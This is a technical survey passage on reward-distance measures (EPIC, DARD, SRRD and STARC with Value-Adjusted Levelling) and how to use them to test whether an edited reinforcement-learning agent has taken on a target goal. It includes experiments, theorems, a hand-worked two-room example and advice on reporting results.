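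For all three methods, dividing by the number of rewards actually found, instead of the number needed for complete coverage, generally gave more accurate distances when data were sparse. Filling in the missing rewards by regression worked when the reward was a simple function of the state and action, but made the estimates worse otherwise.

### Telling agents apart by their inferred rewards

The second experiment by Nyanhongo and colleagues is the closest of these tests to the one an edited agent needs, because it infers rewards from behaviour and then measures the distances between them. It had five steps:

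1. Take several agents that behave differently, or recordings of them.
2. Divide each agent's runs into small sets, and infer one reward from each set. In most of the IRL runs a set had five trajectories.
3. Shuffle the rewards from all the agents and put 70% in a training set and 30% in a test set.
4. For each test reward, find the k closest training rewards under a given distance, and assign it to the agent that appears most often among them.
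5. Repeat the procedure 200 times and average the accuracy.

The researchers used three IRL methods and a set of hand-written rewards in seven domains: the two grid worlds, a simulated drone battle, the strategy game StarCraft II, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the robot-arm recordings in Robomimic, and hospital records from MIMIC-IV. The table gives the accuracy with adversarial IRL. "Direct" means the Pearson distance without canonicalisation.

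| Domain | Direct | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 82.3% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| Bouncing Balls | 41.2% | 46.1% | 49.8% | 56.3% |
| Drone battle | 90.1% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| StarCraft II | 75.1% | 75.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 68.2% | 71.4% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Robomimic | 85.9% | 87.1% | 86.3% | 91.8% |
| MIMIC-IV | 56.5% | 60.7% | 57.6% | 63.3% |

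SRRD had the highest accuracy in 23 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type. In significance tests, it beat EPIC in 22 combinations and DARD in 24. The tests treat the 200 repetitions as independent, which probably overstates the certainty in domains such as MIMIC-IV, where every repetition draws on the same 409 patients. In Robomimic, the accuracies of SRRD and DARD differ by 5.5 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of nearly 10 for each.

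Four of the domains had ten agents, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, and 56.3% accuracy in Bouncing Balls is a good result. In MIMIC-IV, 187 of the patients belonged to one category, and always choosing it would be right 46% of the time, so 63.3% accuracy is much less impressive.

In most domains, the direct comparison did nearly as well as the best distance. Much of what distinguishes the agents must therefore be present in the raw rewards before canonicalisation. This information may reflect the IRL method's errors rather than the agents' goals, because the method tends to make similar errors when given similar runs, and those errors can also identify the agent.

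The experiment shows that rewards inferred from one agent's behaviour tend to be closer to each other than to rewards inferred from another's. A method that failed this test would be useless for comparing an edited agent with an unedited one. The experiment doesn't show that any inferred reward was what the agent was pursuing, and the labels couldn't have shown this because they didn't record the agents' objectives. In the grid world, each agent chose among four moves with fixed probabilities, such as 85% for one direction, wherever it was. The players of Montezuma's Revenge were labelled by score, the Robomimic recordings by whether people or machines had produced them, and the patients by first diagnosis.

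Some grid agents moved in one direction 85% of the time, which is a habit with no evident destination. The classifier still identified these agents from their inferred rewards 86% of the time. It would presumably also distinguish an unedited agent from one whose edit only made it turn left at a junction. The experiment didn't compare this classifier with one that used the trajectories directly, so we don't know whether inferring a reward helped.

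The researchers didn't know the true discount factor, so they also chose the one that gave the best classification. This is reasonable for telling agents apart, but a discount factor chosen to separate two agents may not be the one either agent acts on. Researchers measuring the distance to a target reward should set the discount factor beforehand, based on the agent's training.

Researchers could learn more about goals from a version of this experiment that trains one group of agents to seek A and another to seek B, varying the random seeds, layouts and amount of training within each group. They would then infer a reward from every agent and check which group's rewards are closer to the edited agent's. If the agents that seek B have little in common except where they go, closeness to that group is evidence that the edited agent is also heading for B, at least in layouts where seeking A and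 seeking B lead to different behaviour.

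## STARC: comparing rewards by how they order policies

EPIC and DARD can both give a positive distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically. Skalse and colleagues designed Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) to rule this out. STARC is a family of distances that take the environment's dynamics into account. Every member of the family follows three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward with a linear function c that removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
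2. Divide the result by its norm n, a measure of its overall size, to remove differences in scale. A reward that is now 0 everywhere stays as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards with a metric m.

In symbols,

d(R₁, R₂) = m(c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)))

EPIC has the same structure, but its first step removes only shaping. The usual choices for n and m are the L2 norm and the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values). If both are L2, the distance ranges from 0 for rewards that order policies identically to 2 for rewards that order them in opposite ways. Halving it gives a scale from 0 to 1 like EPIC's, which is convenient in the junction world.

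### Value-Adjusted Levelling

The most practical canonicalisation is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

Here π is any fixed policy, and V^π(s) is the expected return under the reward R when an agent starts in state s and follows π. The expectation is the return from taking action a once and following π afterwards, usually written Q^π(s, a). VAL therefore gives Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), the advantage of the action, which is how much better the action is than what π achieves on average from the same state.

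The formula removes redistribution by averaging over the next state. Shaping adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s). The term γV^π(S′) therefore falls by γΦ(S′) and the term −V^π(s) rises by Φ(s), so the effects of shaping cancel.

Suppose the corridor is one-way and π chooses each of the three moves at the junction a third of the time. The table compares the target reward with the log-policy reward and with a reward that gives 4 for A and nothing for B.

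| Reward | Returns for B, A and C | Average | Advantages of stepping ahead, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 9, 4, 0 | 4.33 | 4.67, −0.33, −4.33 |
| Log-policy | −0.18, −5.18, −9.18 | −4.85 | 4.67, −0.33, −4.33 |
| 4 for A, nothing for B | 0, 4, 0 | 1.33 | −1.33, 2.67, −1.33 |

The corridor allows only one move, so that move has an advantage of 0 under all three rewards. The target and the log-policy reward have the same advantages, so the STARC distance between them is 0, whereas EPIC gave 0.72 and DARD 0.73. The third reward's best policy goes to the wrong place, and its STARC distance from the target is 0.73. DARD gave a distance of 0 for this reward when coverage included only possible moves.

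Skalse and colleagues stress that we must canonicalise both rewards with the same fixed policy. If we canonicalised the target with the random policy, the advantages would be 4.67, −0.33 and −4.33. With a policy that always steps ahead, they would be 0, −5 and −9. The distance between these two versions of the target would be 0.44, when it should be 0. We could easily make this mistake by using each agent's own policy to canonicalise its recovered reward.

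### Rewards as directions

For any policy, we can list how often it takes each action in each state, discounting later steps:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The policy's expected return is the sum of each of these frequencies multiplied by its corresponding reward. In the junction world, a policy that goes to B, A and C with probabilities p, q and r has frequencies of p for stepping ahead, q for left, r for right and 0.9p for the move in the corridor. If we plot every policy in four dimensions, one for each frequency, the points form a flat triangle. Its corners are the policies that always go to B, always go to A and always go to C. In larger worlds the shape is a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and its corners are again policies that never randomise.

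A reward gives every point on the triangle a height, the expected return, and the heights form a tilted plane. Shaping raises or lowers the whole plane without changing its tilt, and scaling makes it steeper or shallower. Neither changes the direction in which return rises fastest, and this direction determines the order of the policies. Skalse and colleagues show that every STARC distance matches the angle between two such directions, up to constant factors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this angle itself as the distance.

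The picture also shows why a gradual change in reward can change behaviour abruptly. Some corner always has the highest return, and it remains the best as the direction turns until another corner has a higher return. Suppose we gradually lower the target's reward for B. The best policy goes to B until that reward falls below about 4.44, then switches to A. At that point, the regret under the target jumps from 0 to 5, while the STARC distance stays close to 0.29.

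Karwowski and colleagues found a related effect in several kinds of small environment, where they optimised imperfect substitutes for a true reward with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the policy reaching the edge of the polytope and turning towards a different corner.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first main result is that a STARC distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically. This follows from a theorem that two rewards share an ordering if and only if they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling, the three differences that standardising removes. Skalse and Abate point out that sharing an ordering is a stricter condition than sharing the best policies.

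The next two results concern regret. Consider every switch from a policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that doesn't lower the return under R₂. Let W be the largest loss that such a switch can cause under R₁, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns under R₁. If this gap is not zero, there are positive constants L and U such that

L × d(R₁, R₂) ≤ W ≤ U × d(R₁, R₂)

The constants depend on the environment and the chosen STARC metric, but not on the rewards.

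The upper bound guarantees a small loss when the distance is small. If two standardised rewards differ by at most ε on any transition, a policy's returns under them differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Switching policies without lowering the return under one reward can therefore lower the return under the other by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Unlike Gleave and colleagues' bound for EPIC, this one covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones, so it still applies if training on the recovered reward stops early.

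The lower bound means that W is large whenever the distance is large. The proof uses the fact that the set of achievable frequencies contains a small ball. If the two rewards point in different directions, we can cross the ball along a line where the return under R₂ is constant but the return under R₁ falls, and it falls further when the angle between the rewards is wider.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other pseudometric with both bounds is equivalent to STARC up to constant factors. If d₁ and d₂ both have these bounds, there are positive constants l and u such that l × d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ u × d₁ for every pair of rewards. A future distance with the same guarantees could have better constants or be easier to compute, but it would shrink to zero exactly when the STARC distance does.

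### What the constants hide

The upper bound is loose. For the target reward in the junction world, the steps of the proof give W ≤ 28d, which is informative only if d is below about 0.035. That is still far better than the bound for EPIC, which was informative only below 0.00016. If we also use the fact that the agent makes just one real choice per run, the constant falls from 28 to 2.8. Nobody is likely to know the best constants for a large maze.

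The table compares the target with four rewards that an inference method might recover. The last two columns give W and the regret of the best policy for the recovered reward, each divided by 9, the gap between the best and worst returns.

| Recovered reward | Distance, VAL with random policy | Distance, projected angle | Largest loss from a switch (W) | Regret of best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
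| Log-policy | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Target, but 8.9 for A | 0.28 | 0.28 | 54% | 0% |
| Target, but −100 for A | 0.66 | 0.72 | 95% | 0% |
| Target, but nothing for B | 0.73 | 0.67 | 100% | 56% |

In the second row, the best policy is correct, but W is 54%. The switch that gives this value starts from a policy that goes to B 98.9% of the time and to C otherwise, and ends at one that always goes to A. Both policies return 8.9 under the recovered reward, but the return under the target falls from 8.9 to 4. This loss doesn't matter if the agent only follows the best policy, but it would if B became unreliable and the agent had to choose between a gamble on B and a guaranteed arrival at A.

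The first three rewards all fit an agent that always goes to B. If the record contains only such an agent's chosen actions, the distance could be anything from 0 to 0.66, depending on the value the inference method happens to give A. A score of 0.6 for a nearly deterministic edited agent may therefore reflect the method's default assumptions. Reading the action probabilities from the network helps if the agent is roughly soft-optimal.

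The last two rows are in opposite order in the two distance columns. Both columns are valid STARC distances, which are equivalent up to constant factors but can still differ on which of two rewards is closer to the target. The choice of fixed policy has a similar effect. If π always steps ahead, the VAL distance for the last row rises from 0.73 to 0.86. Researchers should report the fixed policy and the norms with any STARC score, and shouldn't compare scores from different environments as if they were on one scale.

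### Random worlds

The correlations with regret given earlier for EPIC and DARD come from a test by Skalse and colleagues, who compared many distances in 192 random environments. Each environment had 32 states, and an action could lead to about five of them on average. The discount factor was 0.95. In each environment they drew 16 pairs of random rewards, moved from the first reward of each pair towards the second in 16 steps, and compared the first reward with the reward at each step. Without these intermediate rewards, nearly all the pairs would have been almost unrelated.

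For each of the 49,152 comparisons, they took the best policy under each reward, calculated its regret under the other, and averaged the two regrets. They tested 223 distance measures, most of them combinations of a canonicalisation, a norm and a metric. The table shows how strongly some of them correlated with regret.

| Canonicalisation | L2 norm and metric | Best combination | Worst combination that rescales |
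|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

VAL reached 0.873 with L1 for both the norm and the metric. The best version of DARD, which also used L1 and weighted transitions by their probability in the last step, scored slightly higher than VAL did with L2. A variant of VAL that uses the same weighting and removes shaping but not redistribution scored highest, at 0.876. Weighting by probability evidently gives much of the benefit that removing redistribution would.

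VAL's more convincing advantage is its consistency. It beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric, and it did not fail badly under any choice of norms as long as the rewards were rescaled. When the researchers skipped the rescaling, its correlation with regret fell to between 0.14 and 0.17.

The test probably exaggerates the benefit for a maze agent. Skalse and colleagues drew a separate random reward for every possible next state, so their rewards contained a lot of redistribution for VAL to remove. In a maze where every move succeeds, redistribution changes the reward only for impossible transitions. The experiment also measured regret between best policies rather than the worst-case regret in the theorems.

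### Sampling error in Reacher

In the random worlds, Skalse and colleagues could calculate VAL exactly. They also tested VAL in Reacher, the simulated robot-arm task, where states are lists of 11 continuous numbers. For each reward, they trained a neural network to estimate the value function of a uniformly random policy. They then sampled states and actions uniformly and used the simulator to find the next states. From these samples, they estimated each reward's L2 distance from the true reward, on the scale from 0 to 2.

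| Reward | Distance it should have | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0 | 0.897 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | Small | 1.257 |
| Random | About 1.41 | 1.378 |
| Negative of the true reward | 2 | 1.706 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their sizes are wrong. A reward equivalent to the true one came out at about 0.90, nearly half of the maximum. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the estimate adds up absolute values, so all noise increases the distance. This explains the first row but not the last, where the estimate is too low. A more complete explanation may be that random errors in the two value networks weaken the correlation between the canonicalised rewards, which pulls every score towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

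VAL is vulnerable to such errors because an advantage is a small difference between large numbers. Reacher's discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of about 1 per step adds up to a value of about 100. A 1% error in the value is then as large as the reward for one step.

Researchers can measure this bias by shaping the target reward at random and estimating the distance between the shaped copy and the original. If that estimate is 0.9, an estimate of 1.0 for the edited agent is little evidence of a wrong goal. The shaped copy is only a rough guide, since the value function of another reward may be easier or harder to learn.

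### Is the value function too expensive?

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that VAL needs value functions, which take much more computation than the sample averages in EPIC and DARD. The usual way of finding a value function is iterative and can take about as much computation as value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy. They call this "somewhat contradictory", because researchers compare rewards directly to avoid training policies.

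The objection is weaker in small worlds. VAL evaluates one fixed policy, which can be random, and never has to improve it. In a maze of 100 squares, this means solving 100 linear equations. Because the values are a linear function of the reward, researchers can work out once how often the fixed policy makes each transition from each starting square, then reuse those frequencies for any number of rewards. Comparing 50 samples from a Bayesian posterior with the target then takes little more computation than comparing one.

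In a large environment, each new reward normally needs its own value network, which takes significant compute to train. But evaluating a fixed policy is still easier than training one, because the policy that generates the data doesn't change and researchers don't have to search for better actions. Direct comparison also keeps one of its advantages, since a failure of policy training can't be mistaken for a fault in the reward. Where random actions would be unsafe, researchers could use the policy that produced an existing record as π, although they would still need a reward and a next state for each action they compare.

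The Reacher results suggest that accuracy is a more serious obstacle than computing time. A stable EPIC score that takes little compute may be more useful than a STARC score with a large unknown bias, even though STARC has the stronger theory. In a small maze, computing STARC exactly is practical, and there is little reason to use anything else to compare policy orderings there.

### Fixed dynamics and worst-case regret

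The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, so the Reacher estimates have no proven regret bound. The theorems also apply to one set of dynamics at a time. In the rearranged maze, where stepping ahead leads to A and stepping left leads towards B, the log-policy reward's distance from the target rises from 0 to 0.55. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. For an edited agent, this means calculating a separate distance for each layout in which its goal matters.

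Skalse and colleagues suggest that a standard weaker than worst-case regret might allow more permissive distances. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure the loss in whatever task the reward is used for. One of their examples has a single state and three actions. The first reward assigns the actions 1, 0 and 0, and the second assigns them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. When Δ is 0.01, the halved STARC distance between the two rewards, using VAL with a random policy, is about 0.50. Yet someone who doesn't know which reward is correct can choose the first action and lose at most 0.01.

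Their method considers every reward that fits the evidence and picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The size of that loss shows whether the evidence is good enough for the task. One task they define is planning under changed dynamics. Researchers with an edited agent could use it to estimate how much return they might lose in a new maze by relying on a policy planned from the recovered reward. The estimate would be in units of return, which are easier to interpret than a distance of 0.3.

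### Use since 2025

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists STARC beside EPIC and DARD as a way to evaluate learned rewards without training a policy, but some recent applied work still uses EPIC. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that judge images and text reduced the EPIC distance between their rewards and the true reward in every environment tested. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to track rewards over several rounds of revision and found that they did not move closer to the reference reward. Its tasks run in simulators, so STARC was an option, but EPIC needs no value function and is simpler to apply.

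In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) proposes using STARC for a more ambitious purpose, detecting mesa-optimisers (networks that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own). The method would infer a reward from a system's behaviour and measure that reward's STARC distance from an "ideal" agentic reward, which combines curiosity with a drive to keep many options open. Kapelko doesn't test the idea on a trained system.

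The argument assumes that if a system behaves optimally for some reward, the reward inferred from its behaviour will be close to it in STARC distance. The junction world is a counterexample, since three rewards with the same best policy were up to 0.66 from the target. Even a distance of 0 would not show that the network searches for anything.

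## A worked comparison of edited, unedited and retrained agents

We can do every step of the comparison by hand in a world with three places. An agent moves between a hall, room A and room B. From the hall it can go to A or B, and in either room it can stay or return to the hall. Every move succeeds, runs never end, and the discount factor is 0.5. The target reward is 1 whenever the agent arrives in B or stays there, and the old reward is defined the same way for A.

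### The four agents

The unedited agent is soft-optimal for the old reward and the retrained agent is soft-optimal for the target reward, both with a temperature of 0.5. The two edited agents were each made by a separate edit to the unedited agent. The table shows how often each agent makes the move that suits the target reward and the fraction of time it spends in B in the long run.

| Agent | Hall: go to B | Room A: leave | Room B: stay | Time in B |
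|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.948 | 0.705 | 0.884 | 88% |
| Unedited | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.295 | 1% |
| Edit 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Edit 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 89% |

Both edits worked when judged by time spent in B, and edit 2 did slightly better than retraining. The edits differ only in room A. Once there, the agent stays for 10 steps on average with edit 1 and about 1.1 with edit 2.

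If runs start in the hall, the two edits have almost the same expected return under the target reward, with edit 1 earning 1.71 and edit 2 earning 1.75 out of a possible 2. If runs start in room A, edit 1 earns 0.16 and edit 2 earns 0.83 out of a possible 1.

### From probabilities to distances

The recovered reward for each agent is its log-policy reward, the temperature times the log of each action's probability. We canonicalise it with VAL, using a uniformly random policy, and do the same to the target. Under the target reward, the values of the random policy satisfy

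V(hall) = ½[1 + 0.5V(B)] + ½[0.5V(A)]

V(A) = ½[0.5V(A)] + ½[0.5V(hall)]

V(B) = ½[1 + 0.5V(B)] + ½[0.5V(hall)]

The solution is 0.8 for the hall, 0.267 for A and 0.933 for B. The advantages are therefore

- 1 + 0.5 × 0.933 − 0.8 = 0.667 for going from the hall to B
- 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.267 = 0.133 for leaving A
- 1 + 0.5 × 0.933 − 0.933 = 0.533 for staying in B

These advantages are in the ratio 5 : 1 : 4. The other action in each place has the same advantage with the opposite sign, so three numbers are enough to describe a reward. By symmetry, the old reward gives −5 : −4 : −1.

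The agent with edit 1 has action probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in every place, so a random policy earns the same average log-policy reward everywhere. The advantage of an action is therefore half the gap between the two rewards in that place. The advantage of going to B is 0.25 × log(0.9/0.1) = 0.549.

GenPQR would give the same numbers if researchers specified that the average reward under the random policy is 0 in every place, because the reward it returns would then be an advantage.

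To get the distance, we divide each list of three advantages by its length and take half the L2 distance between the results. The target becomes (0.772, 0.154, 0.617) and edit 1 becomes (0.577, −0.577, 0.577). The distance is

½√(0.194² + 0.732² + 0.040²) = 0.38

| Agent | Advantages of going to B, leaving A and staying in B | Distance from target | Distance from old reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.667, 0.133, 0.533 | 0 | 0.94 |
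| Unedited | −0.667, −0.533, −0.133 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Edit 1 | 0.549, −0.549, 0.549 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Edit 2 | 0.549, 0.549, 0.549 | 0.23 | 0.97 |

Room A accounts for 93% of edit 1's squared distance from the target, although the agent spends only 9% of its time there. Once researchers know the distance, they can list each state's contribution without further computation and use the list to decide which states to examine.

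The distance between the old reward and the target is 0.94 rather than 1 because the two don't rank all policies in exactly opposite orders. Edit 2 is further from the old reward than the target is, because the agent leaves A more readily than it would under the target. A greater distance from the old reward therefore doesn't always mean a smaller distance from the target.

### Why edit 2 does not score zero

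In every place, the most likely action of the agent with edit 2 is the best one for the target reward. The agent still scores 0.23 because, under the soft-optimal behavioural model, a probability of 0.9 implies a strong preference, while the target reward gives only a weak reason to leave A promptly. An extra step in A delays the reward from B, but choosing the wrong door in the hall loses more reward. The retrained agent is therefore less consistent in A (0.705) than in the hall (0.948).

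The goal could still be exactly right, as with the B-seeking agent that sometimes moved at random. An agent that takes the best action for the target 80% of the time and otherwise chooses at random would also have probabilities of 0.9 everywhere.

We can detect the problem without knowing the goal. If an agent is soft-optimal and its reward depends only on the place it enters, its choices in the three places are linked. In the hall it chooses between B and A, in room A between the hall and A, and in room B between B and the hall. The log-odds must then add up:

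log-odds(B over A) = log-odds(B over hall) + log-odds(hall over A)

The object scores that Brown and Young fitted to their maze agents depend on the same condition. The retrained agent satisfies it, since 2.03 + 0.87 = 2.90. For edit 2, the right-hand side is 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.40, so the agent should go from the hall to B 98.8% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time. For edit 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the agent should choose between the rooms at random. Neither edited agent is exactly soft-optimal for a reward based on places.

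### A record without room A

Both edited agents enter room A on one in ten of their choices in the hall. A record of ten such choices has a 35% chance of containing no visit to A, in which case it cannot distinguish the two edits.

The missing visits can also make both edited agents look better than they are. Suppose the software that estimates the probabilities fills in 0.5 for each action in room A. Both edited agents then score 0.15, which is lower than either true score. If the retrained agent's record lacks room A too, edit 1 appears to be only 0.09 from the retrained agent's recovered reward, when the true distance is 0.38. This is because the software fills in the same values for both agents in the one place where they behave differently.

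### The same agent under EPIC

The retrained agent's STARC distance from the target is 0, but its EPIC distance depends on which transitions we include. With three places and two actions, there are 18 combinations of place, action and next place, but only six can occur. The table gives the canonicalised rewards for those six.

| Move | Target | Log-policy reward of the retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
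| Hall to B | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Hall to A | −0.33 | −0.64 |
| A to hall | −0.33 | 0.13 |
| Staying in A | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| Staying in B | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| B to hall | −0.33 | −0.60 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.85, which gives a distance of 0.27. The log-policy reward does not depend on where an action leads, so over all 18 combinations the correlation is almost exactly 0 and the distance is 0.71, the same as for an unrelated reward.

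As in the rearranged maze, the log-policy reward matches the target only under the recorded dynamics. If someone swaps the two doors in the hall, the best policy for this reward goes to A, returns to the hall and repeats this for ever. That policy has a regret of 2, the largest possible, and the STARC distance rises from 0 to 0.80.

If we instead require the recovered reward to depend only on the place the agent enters, the reward fitted to the retrained agent matches the target apart from scale and a constant. Its distance from the target is then 0 under EPIC, and 0 under STARC with either arrangement of the doors.

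The edited agents have no exact fit of this form, but we can find the best approximate fit by maximum likelihood, weighting the three places equally. We rescale each reward in the table so that the best place is worth 1 and the worst 0.

| Agent | Hall | Room A | Room B | STARC distance from target | EPIC distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unedited | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
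| Edit 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Edit 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Basing the inferred reward only on places makes it easier to interpret. With edit 1, the agent acts roughly as if it had gained the new goal and kept most of the old one. With edit 2, it acts as if it wanted B and slightly disliked A. The restriction also halves edit 2's STARC distance, because such a reward cannot exactly reproduce the agent's even confidence.

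### Measuring the noise

In a real experiment, sampling error would keep the retrained agent from scoring exactly 0. The distance between rewards inferred from two random halves of the agent's record shows how large this error is.

Suppose we record 100 of the retrained agent's choices in each place and split the record in half. In one half, the agent goes to B 48 times out of 50, leaves A 34 times and stays in B 45 times. In the other half, the counts are 46, 37 and 43. The rewards recovered from the two halves are 0.09 apart, even though both come from the same agent. Because each half has less data, this gap is about twice the typical error for the full record when the errors are small and random. With this much data, we could trust a difference of 0.15 between edit 1 and edit 2, but not one of 0.03.

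The same check also identifies near-random agents, whose distances mean little. Suppose such an agent happens to go to B 51 times in 100, leave A 50 times and stay in B 50 times. It scores 0.34, which is better than edit 1. But if the counts are 28, 24 and 26 in one half of the record and 23, 26 and 24 in the other, the two halves are about 1.0 apart.

Comparing halves won't reveal errors that both halves share, such as those caused by a wrong behavioural model. Finding these requires an agent whose reward is known. *IR³* used language models trained on five known reward models. It inferred a reward for each by contrasting the model's responses before and after that training. The correlations between the inferred and known rewards ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. Without canonicalisation, these correspond to Pearson distances of 0.21 to 0.26.

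New models trained on the inferred rewards behaved much like the originals. In head-to-head comparisons, a judge preferred the new model's responses 46% to 49% of the time. So a distance of about 0.25 can be the best a method achieves, even when the model was trained on the exact reward used for comparison. An edited agent with the same distance should therefore not count as a failure.

### Reporting three distances

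Researchers should report the distance from the edited agent's recovered reward to the target reward, the old reward and the retrained agent's recovered reward. The third distance is useful because both recovered rewards come from the same method, so some of the method's errors may cancel.

The triangle inequality limits which combinations of distances are possible. In the two-room world, an agent within 0.2 of the old reward must be at least 0.74 from the target. A result outside these limits means someone used a different fixed policy, coverage distribution or sample for one of the pairs.

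Edit 1 reduced the distance to the target by 60%, from 0.94 to 0.38, but it is misleading to say that it took the agent 60% of the way from the old reward to the target. For EPIC and for the halved STARC distance used here, a distance d corresponds to a correlation or cosine of 1 − 2d². The unedited agent's 0.94 therefore corresponds to −0.79, edit 1's 0.38 to 0.71 and edit 2's 0.23 to 0.89.

One retrained agent may also be a poor reference. Brown and Young found that when the first and second goals shared a feature, such as colour, further training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature. The agent then learned to value the new goal's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. If rooms A and B have the same colour, an agent retrained from the unedited one may mostly seek that colour.

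When the true reward is unavailable, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping learned rewards by their distance from each other, because a large group is more likely to be correct if its members come from different methods or data. This is another reason to retrain several agents and to start some of them from scratch. We can then check whether the edited agent's recovered reward falls inside the group formed by the retrained agents' rewards.

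### Choosing the distance

The choice of distance depends on which dynamics the conclusion has to cover. STARC suits the recorded environment, or a known change such as swapped doors if researchers recalculate the distance for the new dynamics. EPIC suits changes that nobody can specify yet. Skalse and colleagues also describe distances similar to STARC that don't depend on the dynamics but have weaker guarantees. Any conclusion that goes beyond the recorded environment needs a reward defined in terms of places or objects.

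Researchers should choose the set of transitions before they see the scores. The distance between the retrained agent's log-policy reward and the target can correctly be reported as 0, 0.27 or 0.71, depending on the set.

### What the patterns suggest

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The edited agent is as close to the target as the retrained agents are, and far from the old reward | Changed goal | Predict its choices in new layouts where A and B call for different moves |
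| It is clearly closer to the target than the unedited agent, but clearly further than the retrained agents | Partial change | Find which states contribute most to the distance |
| Two halves of its record are about as far apart as the edited and unedited agents | Noise | Record more choices and report the strength of its preferences |
| The retrained agents are far from the target, or the unedited agent is far from the old reward | Failed inference or failed training | Apply the method to a simulated agent whose reward is known |

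In the two-room world, edit 1 fits the second row. For edit 2, a different kind of noise in the agent's choices is a better explanation than a partial change, even though 0.23 is well above the retrained agent's 0. The additivity check showed that the behavioural model was wrong for this agent, and the agent's best action was right in every place. A partial change should leave some choices that favour the old goal, as edit 1 does in room A.

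An intermediate distance can also reflect how an agent reaches its goal. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports EPIC distances for Reacher, where the true reward depends on the position of the fingertip but not on how the arm bends. Rewards each inferred from one way of bending the arm were far from the true reward. Combining them by taking the highest value for each transition reduced the distance. The reward inferred from an edited agent that always approaches B from the left might be far from the target for the same reason, so the comparison needs starting points from which other approaches are better.

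If the unedited agent's recovered reward is far from its training reward, as in the last row, the inference may have failed, or the agent may have learned a different objective, as the maze agent did when it learned to head for the corner. Testing the inference method on a simulated agent with a known reward can distinguish these explanations, because a sound method should recover that reward.

Uncertainty that grows with more data is another warning. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) update a probability distribution over rewards in rounds, using each round's result as the prior for the next. The distribution should narrow each time. They treat any widening as a possible sign that the data conflict or that the form of the reward is wrong. With an edited agent, the distribution could widen if the early rounds used data from the hall and room B and the later ones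 used data from room A.

### Whether anyone has run the whole procedure

A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that infers a reward from the behaviour of an agent with edited activations or weights and then measures that reward's distance from the target, although such work may have been published elsewhere. Several studies have carried out some of these steps.

*Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?* (2026) describes a design whose agents most closely match those compared here. It trains a small language model to put commitments first when allocating resources, and trains a matched model on the target policy as a positive control. A separate AI agent then edits the first model's weights so that it keeps a commitment unless the alternative offers a large enough extra benefit. The design scores answers to held-out questions and doesn't require inferring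 a reward.

One of its rules would improve any test of an edit. The editing agent must record which types of case it expects the edit to change, including side effects, and the researchers lock both the edit and the prediction before anyone scores the held-out cases. In the two-room world, an editor who predicted that the agent would leave A promptly would be wrong about edit 1, no matter how much time the agent spent in B.

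Other studies judge an edit by what the agent does afterwards. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (Zhang, Wang and Lin, 2026) reports a change to 65 rows of the table that converts words into vectors in a robot policy. Success on held-out instructions containing the edited words rose from 74.3% to 87.5%, and nothing changed in 430 other episodes. In one example, when instructed to activate the cooking appliance's heat source, the original policy picked up a plate, while the edited one turned the stove knob. The edit may have corrected how the policy interprets a few words without affecting what it pursues, but success rates alone are not enough to determine whether its objective changed.

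*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) combines an internal edit with inferred preferences. The researchers used a language model's choices between pairs of tasks to fit a utility score to each of 6,000 tasks, then found a direction in the model's activations that predicts the scores. They added this direction to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from those for the other's. The share of choices for the first task ranged from about 1% to 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the edit. A random direction of the same size had no effect. To complete the comparison, researchers would need to fit new utilities to the edited model's choices and measure their distance from a target chosen before the edit.

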